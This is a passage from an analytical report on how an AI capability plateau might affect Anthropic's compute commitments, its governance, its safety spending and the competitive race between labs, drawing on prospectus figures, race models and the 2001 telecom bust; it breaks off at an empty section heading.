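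Customers have made no comparable commitment, and most can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue, or sales signed but not yet delivered. That is less than two months of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, but its own commitments are still more than eighty times as large as theirs. The company wrote in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash its commitments require. It also told investors to expect slower growth.

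### Why the totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's compute commitments at between $475 billion and $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different commitments, and partly because Anthropic signed new contracts during the autumn. The lowest figures cover only some suppliers. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives one of these, from Reuters, which saw a confidential draft of the prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the highest.

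| Total | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | Future purchases of cloud computing from the main suppliers (Kahn) |
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, September | Expected spending over a decade with six infrastructure partners (KSL) |
| Up to $750 billion | Prospectus of 26 October | The cloud purchases plus leases of chips (Kahn) |
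| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases on sites not yet open (Rijo) |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated (EconoTimes) |

Even the largest total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

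Anthropic may never have to pay all of the $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion (24%) is in agreements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier securing finance or a permit. The firmest part is probably the $276.2 billion promised to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the capacity arrives. If a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it also start a year late.

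Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, about $44 billion in total. But either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic could therefore leave for less than $4 billion. SpaceX could also take the capacity back, which is a risk while compute is scarce but would hardly be one in a plateau.

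The payments peak before 2031. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion, including that first year, by the end of 2030. That is an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is spread from 2031 to 2045.

At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic has to order compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in, and that it plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile. This means it tries to be able to pay its bills in all but the worst tenth of the outcomes it foresees. But Amodei said this before Anthropic signed many of its current contracts, and an industry-wide plateau could easily fall within that worst tenth, since Anthropic expects its models to keep improving.

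### A lab that stops training new models

A common argument holds that a plateau would make the labs rich. Their costs are high because they keep training new models, and if better models were no longer possible, a lab could stop training and profit from the ones it has. Anthropic's half-year accounts allow a rough test of this argument.

Revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion imply total costs of $17 billion. Compute accounts for $12.1 billion, which leaves $4.9 billion for salaries, sales and everything else. The table changes one thing at a time and holds the rest constant.

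| First half of 2026, $ billion (rounded) | Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 16.3 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| No research compute | 16.3 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.9 | +9.0 |
| No research compute, prices halved | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0 | 4.9 | +0.9 |
| Prices halved, all compute still owed | 8.1 | 2.4 | 9.7 | 4.9 | −8.8 |

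The second row supports the argument. If it had spent nothing on research compute, Anthropic would have kept 55 cents of every dollar of revenue as operating profit. Keeping its safety research, at the 6% share of research compute that Anthropic measured in July, would have cost roughly $0.6 billion and still left a profit of $8.4 billion.

This profit depends on prices staying where they are. If prices halved and customers used the models no more than before, nearly all of the profit would disappear, and the $0.6 billion for safety would take most of what remained. Lower prices would normally increase use, so the third row is somewhat pessimistic. If use doubled, revenue would return to $16.3 billion and the profit would be $6.6 billion, even with the extra cost of serving customers. Prices have also fallen much less than this so far. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third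 quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5% of the third quarter's sales.

The fourth row is the most troubling because it removes the saving the argument depends on. A lab that has already agreed to pay for its compute saves nothing by leaving the chips idle. In this case, Anthropic would have lost $8.8 billion in six months, more than half of its original revenue. Its researchers would have plenty of chips, but its managers would be looking for cuts everywhere else, above all in staff.

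Anthropic did not have to pay for all of its compute in that half-year regardless of use, so the last row is an extreme case for the past. It may be too mild for the future, because the commitments grow so quickly. If revenue had stayed at the third quarter's pace, about $68 billion a year, the $70.7 billion due for compute in the following twelve months would slightly exceed it, even before salaries. From October 2027, the shortfall on compute alone would be about $49 billion a year. If prices also halved, the shortfall would be about $83 billion a year, and the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover less than two years. The share sale would cover at most one more year.

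The same figures look much less alarming if growth continues. Revenue needs to reach about 1.7 times the third quarter's pace to cover the compute bills of 2028 to 2030, and two more quarters of growth like the last one would be enough. So the contracts are not reckless by the standards of Anthropic's recent growth. But under them, stopping research would make financial sense only in a fairly narrow range of futures, where prices hold up and suppliers agree to take back unwanted capacity.

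### Stopping alone and stopping together

A lab might make a lot of money by ending its research, but none has tried. The usual explanation is that its customers would leave for a better model, and Anthropic's own year suggests that they would leave quickly. Mowshowitz attributes the weak third quarter partly to users' dislike of several new versions of Claude, while OpenAI's Astra was impressing people. Some observers also blamed a seasonal dip in use. A few disappointing releases seem to have slowed the company's growth within months, and a lab that released nothing would presumably fare much worse.

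Anthropic's growth also depends heavily on existing customers, who by the end of September were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. They pay by use, so they could cut back as easily as they expanded. About 250 of them had each spent more than $10 million in twelve months, which gives them good reason to compare suppliers.

In an industry-wide plateau, customers would have no better model to switch to, so a lab could cut its research without losing them as long as its rivals did the same. But those rivals could use their savings to lower prices. Labs that stop improving together are therefore more likely to lose revenue on each customer they keep, while a lab that stops alone mainly loses customers.

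Cutting prices would hurt profits more than losing customers. If Anthropic had ended its research compute, losing half its business would still have left it a profit of about $2.1 billion in the half-year, because it would no longer have paid to serve the customers who left. Halving prices would have left only $0.9 billion, because the cost of serving customers would have stayed the same. The difference disappears if Anthropic has to pay for the departed customers' compute anyway.

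A plateau would also be hard to recognize when it arrived. A lab that cut its research after one poor year would be betting that no rival was about to find a new method. Anthropic seems unlikely to make that bet early. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core plan is to build AI that improves itself, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic would therefore probably keep spending on research compute well into a plateau, and the $9 billion profit would arrive late, if at all.

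### Who could force a cut in safety work

A fall in Anthropic's share price would put pressure on the company by giving someone a reason to demand savings or faster growth, and the means to insist. It would not take money out of the company, since traders on the exchange pay each other. Anthropic's unusual structure is meant to limit such pressure.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This structure protects directors who spend money on safety from claims that they should have maximised profit, but it does not require them to spend it. A board could decide in good faith that humanity is best served if Anthropic survives, and that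 survival requires cuts. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance, and shareholders who have just lost money are unlikely to sue for more safety research.

A second protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove a majority of the board, so investors cannot take control of the board by buying shares. But the trust has no money to invest in the company, so if the company could not pay its bills, the trustees would face the same unpleasant choices as anyone else who appoints a board. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a body for good governance in general rather than AI safety in particular. He also notes that the founders can overrule it if the employees support them.

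The seven founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. This rules out a hostile takeover. If Anthropic were struggling, an activist fund that bought a stake and campaigned for cuts could not win such a vote without the founders. Suppliers that have invested in Anthropic mostly hold shares with no votes. The weakness is that this protection depends on the founders' judgment. They own a lot of stock, though they have pledged to give most of it away, and they may care about the share price for the company's sake even if not for their own.

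Employees are a less obvious source of pressure. Much of their pay comes in shares, so if the share price halved, anyone counting on those shares would in effect take a pay cut. The company would have to pay more in cash, give out more shares and dilute the other owners, or accept that people would leave. Employees other than the founders also receive a special class of share with votes on a few matters. These votes give a workforce that cares about safety some say in how Anthropic is governed, but the people who hold them also have savings that depend on the share price, and the votes don't stop a safety researcher from leaving for a better offer.

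None of these arrangements binds the people who finance Anthropic's compute. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which would make the money harder to get just as revenue disappointed. The notes in that title, linked to the chip company Broadcom, cover Anthropic's chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At that rate, $1 billion of debt grows to $1.54 billion in five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of borrowing behind Anthropic's data centres and chips, and finds that Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the chip financing if Anthropic stops paying.

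Lenders and suppliers can refuse to relax a contract or lend more until they see a plan to save money, and a board that depends on them will usually produce one. They rarely tell a company which researchers to dismiss. If outside pressure did lead to a safety cut, it would most likely come through a refinancing rather than a shareholder vote. The cut would save very little, since the commitments due over the next twelve months are nearly sixty times the compute cost of safety research. Managers under pressure sometimes make small cuts as a signal to lenders, but the finances alone would give them little reason to cut safety research.

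### The promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training models it could not make safe, whatever other labs did. This promise was supposed to hold under commercial pressure, but Anthropic dropped it when it revised the policy in February 2026. The company now promises to disclose more, including through regular risk reports, and to make safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. It also keeps a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

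Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, defended the change by telling Time magazine that stopping training would help nobody while Anthropic's competitors were "blazing ahead". The policy similarly argues that if only careful developers pause, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research on the best models.

Critics answered that the old promise was valuable because it did not depend on rivals. Other labs were already racing when Anthropic made it in 2023, and a promise to stop only when stopping requires little sacrifice barely restrains anyone. Under the old rules, a dangerous capability could also act as a tripwire. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, feared that without one, danger might grow gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

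A lone pause by Anthropic would probably not have slowed OpenAI or Google much, and the worked example suggests it would have been expensive. But the critics are right that the company has kept the freedom to decide case by case, and it now makes those decisions with public shareholders and $900 billion of commitments. The prospectus is consistent with the revision. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, although Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

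A plateau would weaken Anthropic's stated reason for not promising to pause training. If no lab's models were improving much, rivals could not get far ahead during a pause, so Anthropic would give up little by promising one. The promise would also matter less, because it covered the training of more dangerous models, and labs would be developing few of those. The remaining risks would come mainly from how labs deployed and monitored their existing models, which a pause in training does not address.

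The labs would be under the most pressure to hurry when someone found a method that ended the plateau. They would have idle chips to try it on and years of unpaid bills, and the argument about rivals would apply again at full strength. Anthropic's narrower promise to delay might not help, because it applies only if Anthropic is ahead, and after a long plateau the labs could be nearly level. A plateau would therefore be a good time to restore the old commitment, because Anthropic would give up least by doing so then, but the commitment would matter only if Anthropic could not drop it again as soon as progress resumed.

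For now, Anthropic expects AI progress to speed up rather than plateau. In the amendment of 2 November, it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress.

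## Competition when no lab stays ahead

In a plateau, slower labs would catch up with faster ones, and customers would find the best models harder to tell apart. This could either calm the industry or make competition fiercer. The market for AI models in autumn 2026 is a partial preview, because no lab held a lead for long and prices were falling steeply, although models were still improving quickly.

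### Prices and customers in autumn 2026

Labs charge businesses by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. In October, an index of token prices from the data firm Silicon Data fell below $1 per million tokens, down 54% from its peak of $2.07 in late May (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). An index of what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, from the spending management company Ramp, was down 48% from its February peak of $1.22.

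Some list prices fell further. The table uses prices from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). "Saved text" is the earlier part of a conversation, which is billed at a discount when a model rereads it. Woolf estimates that it accounts for 96% to 99% of a coding agent's token costs.

| $ per million tokens, early summer to end of September 2026 | Input | Output | Saved text |
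|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna models | 1.00 → 0.10 | 6.00 → 0.50 | 0.10 → 0.01 |
| OpenAI's Sol models | 5.00 → 2.00 | 30.00 → 10.00 | 0.50 → 0.10 |
| Anthropic's Opus models | 5.00 → 4.00 | 25.00 → 20.00 | 0.50 → 0.20 |

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been reacting to each other, and both released cheaper models on 22 September. Chinese open-weight models added to the pressure. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in May, and an unnamed industry insider told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that DeepSeek was charging little more than the cost of the electricity (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, 2026). In July, OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80%. Woolf points out that without that cut, Luna would have lost to V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Google and Amazon also released new models in the autumn.

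Competition explains only part of the fall in prices. Prices have also fallen because customers have moved to smaller models, agents reuse more saved text, and, according to Anthropic, its newest Opus model takes less compute to run. Labs' profit margins have therefore probably shrunk less than their prices. But the cost of renting AI chips has risen this year (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so a lab that rents its compute can pay more for each chip while earning less for each token.

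Customers switch easily. A programmer can change models with one setting, and Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one lab to another within a month. Many customers also want to spend less. Axios reported in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* that 40% of companies in a survey by the consultancy Bain said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Ramp found that business spending on tokens was flat in August and September although use kept growing, and by November the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Data from Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different models, show spending still rising, so the slowdown may be limited to certain customers.

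Safeguards cost a bigger share of revenue when prices fall. If monitoring like OpenAI's had added 20% to the compute Anthropic used to serve customers in the first half of 2026, the extra cost would have been about 3% of Anthropic's revenue. If prices had been half as high, it would have been about 6%.

### How quickly followers catch up

In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open-weight ones, had trailed American models by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

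These averages may understate how far the followers trail. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days but still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a different index.

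The gap was wider in hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Models that seem similar to ordinary customers can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

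A plateau would shrink these gaps even if followers stayed as many months behind. A lag of four months and 8 points means the frontier was moving at about 2 points a month. If it slowed to half a point a month, a four-month lag would amount to only 2 points. That gap would be too small to measure reliably, because Epoch AI's margin of error for GPT-5.5 runs from 3 points below its score to almost 8 above. If the frontier stopped moving, open-weight models could match it within a year, even by the more cautious estimates.

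A lab can monitor how customers use a model that runs on its own computers, refuse to serve dangerous customers, or withdraw the model. It can't do any of these things with a model that customers have downloaded. These precautions prevent less harm once a downloadable model has the same capabilities. The wide gap in hacking ability between hosted and downloadable models suggests that the precautions still prevent a good deal of harm now.

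### A race that rewards carelessness

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition can reduce safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's precautions matter.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

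Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
2. If it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, its AI is more likely by *ε* to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

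Teams cut precautions until a further cut would do them as much harm as good, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this formula gives 1 or more, they choose complete safety. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams settle on 0.2, with an 80% chance. If enmity (*e*) drops to 0.5, two teams are completely safe and five have a 60% chance of disaster.

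The outcome changes when all the teams can see one another's capabilities. The most capable team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how safe it can be. If its lead is *Δ*, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by at least *Δ* to overtake it. When the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, the extra risk cancels out what the second team would gain from winning, so the second team doesn't try. With *e* at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is ahead by 0.05 chooses 0.05, so the race is most dangerous when the teams are almost level.

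This is worrying for a plateau, because leads would shrink and labs can follow each other's progress through public tests. But enmity might fall too, since a lab would lose little by coming second if the best model were only slightly better than the next. If a leader's lead and enmity both halved, it would be as safe as before.

The model also assumes a single finish line and one winner, which poorly describes companies selling similar products year after year. It better fits the rush for a new method at the end of a plateau.

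### Why labs race, and what a plateau would change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs would go through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of each new level of capability, but also means spending longer at that level. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all the labs.

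Gan assumes that three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to the model, the labs would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6% if a common rule set the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint value.

To explain the difference, Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the risk of catastrophe added up over time, before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, the labs accept a month's delay if it lowers this hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. This threshold has three parts. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *π* is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize,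 and *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's chance of that prize.

| Part of the motive | Size, points per month | Why it makes a lab hurry | What a plateau might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, *r* | 0.25 | Money is worth more now than later. | Raise it, if investors grow impatient |
| Shared hazard, (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 | A lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. | Raise it, if more labs reach the frontier |
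| Contest, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5 | A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize. | Lower it, if the prize shrinks or a head start matters less |

A plateau would mainly reduce what labs stand to gain from competing. If customers switch easily, a lab gets little lasting benefit from being first, which lowers *κ*, and if models stop improving, there is a smaller prize to win, which lowers *π*. Halving either *κ* or *π* makes the takeoff period about 29 months long and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49%.

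Adding labs has the opposite effect. With four or five racing labs instead of three, the takeoff period shrinks to under 15 months and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81%. If a plateau halved *κ* but also increased the number of labs from three to five, Gan's formula would put the threshold at about 6.9 points, still below 8.3. On these numbers, the weaker contest would outweigh the effect of the extra labs.

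The contest's dominance is partly built into the model. Gan chose *κ* so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, so the contest makes up whatever the other two parts do not. The discount rate, equivalent to about 3% a year, is also low for a risky company. At 12% a year, the contest would still be the largest part, supplying a little over 5 points while the first two parts supplied 3. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk from racing is less certain. Gan puts it at 91% if the contest is removed from the model first, but only 39% if the shared hazard is removed first. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 20%.

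Revenue from customers does not affect the labs' decisions in this model. The model therefore describes a race for a lasting prize rather than price competition, and a plateau could weaken that race without easing competition for customers.

Gan also finds that if one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only a little, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if every lab followed the rule. This gives some support to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause, though one lab slowing still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. In another of Gan's results, if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Open-weight releases only partly achieve this, because they come months late and rarely include everything the developer learned.

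### When skipping checks pays

As a simpler example of the same forces, suppose a lab can skip some safety checks to release a model sooner. Skipping them raises its chance of winning a prize *V* by 20 percentage points but adds a 5% chance of a loss *L*. On average, the lab gains 0.20 × *V* and loses 0.05 × *L*, so skipping the checks is a net gain whenever *L* is less than four times *V*.

| Situation | Prize *V* | Loss *L* | Expected gain from skipping | Expected loss | Decision |
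|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 10 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Skip |
| Plateau, healthy lab | 5 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Check |
| Plateau, lab near failure | 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Skip |

Smaller prizes help safety only if the labs stay solvent. A plateau that halves the prize makes the lab careful as long as it still has a lot to lose. If the plateau has also wiped out most of the lab's value, the gamble becomes worthwhile again, which is the risk-shifting problem from the discussion of OpenAI's finances.

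During fast progress, the labs would be better off if they all ran the checks. Two equal labs, for example, might each have a 50% chance of the prize of 10. Each expects to earn 5 if both run the checks and 3.5 if both skip them, because then neither gets ahead and both carry the risk. But a lab that runs the checks while its rival skips them expects only 3, so each lab skips them whatever the other does.

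The 20-point gain in the chance of winning also depends on how close the labs are. Releasing a month earlier hardly changes who wins when one lab is far ahead, but it may decide the winner when the labs are evenly matched. In a plateau, the healthy lab would start skipping checks if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than 30 percentage points.

*L* should include only the losses a lab avoids by running its own checks, such as lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of a disaster that would ruin every lab may not restrain any of them. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, a lab can't protect itself by waiting, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision.

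*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more hopeful. Two firms in its model can watch each other, pause and start again. They race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high, and at intermediate levels either can happen. The paper differs from Tan's because it assumes a lab can still respond to what its rival does. That assumption seems more realistic for ordinary model releases than for a single decisive one. If it holds, a plateau could also do harm by making disaster seem unlikely, because labs would then have less reason to hold back.

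Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a lab can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his co-authors found instead that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, while real labs can react to their rivals. A plateau might help, since a lab's unreleased models would be little better than the ones on sale, so it would have less to hide.

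### Level rivals may compete harder

A price war can increase the prize for getting ahead, whereas the race models assume the prize shrinks when progress slows. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, argue that a firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profits before and after the innovation. When rivals are level, strong competition cuts their current profits by more than it would cut their profits if they got ahead, so they innovate to escape it. A firm that is behind has less reason to innovate, because competition would remove most of the profit from catching up.

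To test this, they used data on 311 companies listed in London from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were in each industry, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The rise and fall were steeper in industries where firms were technologically close. Since innovation can also affect competition, they checked the result using privatizations, the European single market and competition rulings, which changed how hard firms competed for reasons mostly unrelated to innovation, and found the same pattern.

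In the example of skipped checks, *V* should then be the difference between a lab's profit when it leads and its profit when it is level. Suppose a leading lab earns 10 and a level one earns 5, so the prize is 5 and a lab with 30 to lose runs its checks. A price war then cuts the leader's profit to 9 and the level lab's to 1. Both earn less, but the prize for getting ahead rises to 8. The expected gain from skipping the checks rises to 1.6, so the lab skips them.

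These findings concern patents in British industry, not safety, and they don't show that firms cut corners to innovate. They also depend on there being something left to discover. In a deep plateau, more research might achieve little, and labs would look for other ways to escape the price war, such as cheaper computing or more convenient products. The danger to safety would be greatest if most labs believed a breakthrough was close. An earlier version of the study, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2002), adds that firms may innovate more when under pressure from debt, so large compute bills might not stop labs from trying to innovate.

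### Whether customers will pay for safety

Labs could also escape a price war by offering safer models, if customers would pay for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds some reason to expect they would. In Tsoy's model, one lab sells access to an AI system to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. When the system makes a harmful mistake, the business using it is fined or its reputation suffers. Both the lab and the businesses can spend money to make such mistakes rarer.

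Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their combined profits. Having fewer accidents lowers a business's costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Some of that spending is wasted for the industry as a whole because it only moves customers from one business to another, but the public gets safer products.

A lab may invest too little in safety because it bears none of the accident costs and receives only part of the benefit of preventing them. Suppose better training would cost a lab $6 million and save its customers $10 million. If bargaining gave the lab half of those savings through higher fees, it would earn $5 million, which is less than the training costs, so it would not do the training. Tsoy's main model has only one lab, so it doesn't show whether competition would increase safety investment. Competing labs might try to win customers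 by being safer, or they might be able to charge even less for safety.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller harms such as bad advice and toxic language. Customers have good reason to care about these harms and can see many of them. If model capabilities plateau, labs might well compete to reduce these harms.

Customers would have much more trouble judging rare failures than everyday performance. Even with performance, which they see every day, Woolf writes that users can hardly tell new models apart except by "subjective vibes". Suppose a customer's agents went wrong about once in 47,000 decisions, the rate at which Anthropic's monitor blocked the company's own agents. A business that used them for 10,000 decisions would have about an 81% chance of seeing no failures. One that used them for a million decisions would expect around 21 failures and could compare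 suppliers, as long as it recognized the failures. But no customer can learn from its own experience whether a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster.

Even customers who could see that risk might not pay to reduce it. A company that buys an AI model cares about its own losses, but if the model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the harm falls on other people. So far, customers seem to have switched models for other reasons. Kharazian and Woolf attribute the switching in 2026 to new models and lower prices, and neither mentions safety.

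Independent tests could give customers the information they lack. Six AI and chip companies each promised to hire an outside auditor or evaluator when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. But Gan notes that the accord does not require them to publish the results. If the results stay private, a lab that spends more on preventing disasters will find it hard to prove this to customers and even harder to charge them for it.

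## The telecom bust of 2001 and today's data centres

A plateau could turn the compute scarcity of 2026 into a glut. American telecom companies created a glut in the late 1990s by laying far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Theirs is the closest recent case of a huge build-out for demand that arrived late, though the bust that followed involved no plateau.

### How the fibre glut arose

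In the late 1990s, investors, officials and telecom companies widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than tenfold a year. Traffic had grown about that fast for a while in the mid-1990s. But Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, found in his slides *Internet growth myths* that by the late 1990s it was only about doubling each year. He quoted Business Week and a former chairman of the US telecom regulator repeating versions of the myth, and noted that nobody had produced hard data for it.

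Odlyzko (2010) traced part of the claim's history in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. A US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 repeated the claim and credited UUNet, one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. But Odlyzko explained in a later message that UUNet's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not about traffic. People had taken one company's building programme as evidence of demand. Anyone who cites today's data-centre orders as proof that customers will want the compute risks making the same error.

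Traffic that grows tenfold each year multiplies by 1,000 in three years, while traffic that doubles each year multiplies by eight. If a company built for tenfold growth and traffic only doubled each year, it would have 125 times the capacity it needed after three years, and traffic would take another seven years to fill it.

IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) puts spending on American fibre during the boom at more than $100 billion. Companies borrowed much of the money. Global Crossing, which ran undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which owned UUNet, followed in July with about $41 billion, after admitting that its accounts were false. The cable companies that survived lost 90% or more of their peak value, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*.

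According to widely quoted estimates from 2002, less than 5% of the fibre was in use. That figure somewhat exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre, so companies sensibly lay spare strands while the trench is open.

Global Crossing's business plan assumed that traffic would double each year, which was about right. But it also wrongly assumed that competitors would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Many of those competitors believed the myth that traffic was growing much faster. An AI lab that plans cautiously could get into similar trouble if rivals with surplus compute push down the price of what it sells.

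### What happened to Bell Labs

The bust soon reached the companies that made network equipment. The largest in the United States was Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, the research organization that had invented the transistor. Lucent had lent its customers money to buy its products, and when those customers failed, it lost both the loans and the orders.

Lucent's sales fell by about 60% between its 2001 and 2003 financial years, from roughly $21 billion to $8.5 billion. Its research and development budget, most of which went on products, fell by nearly the same proportion, from about $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion. Its workforce shrank from more than 100,000 in 2000 to about 35,000 in 2003, partly because it had sold or spun off whole divisions. Some long-term research at Bell Labs survived these cuts, but in 2008, two years after Lucent merged with its French rival Alcatel, the combined company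 withdrew from basic physics. The journal Nature reported that only four scientists were left in the fundamental physics department.

Lucent spent about 17% of its sales on research and development both before and after the crash, so it did not cut research harder than the rest of the business during the crisis itself. But a constant share is poor protection, because a lab could keep safety at 6% of its research compute throughout a bust and still cut safety compute by more than half if its total research compute fell that much.

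The bust was also only one cause of Bell Labs' later withdrawal from physics. Bell Labs had depended on the profits of a telephone monopoly, which the US government broke up in 1984. An AI lab can't sell its models without some of its safety research, whereas few of Lucent's customers needed results in fundamental physics. Safety research on risks that customers don't notice is more like Bell Labs' physics research.

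### The data-centre build-out in 2026

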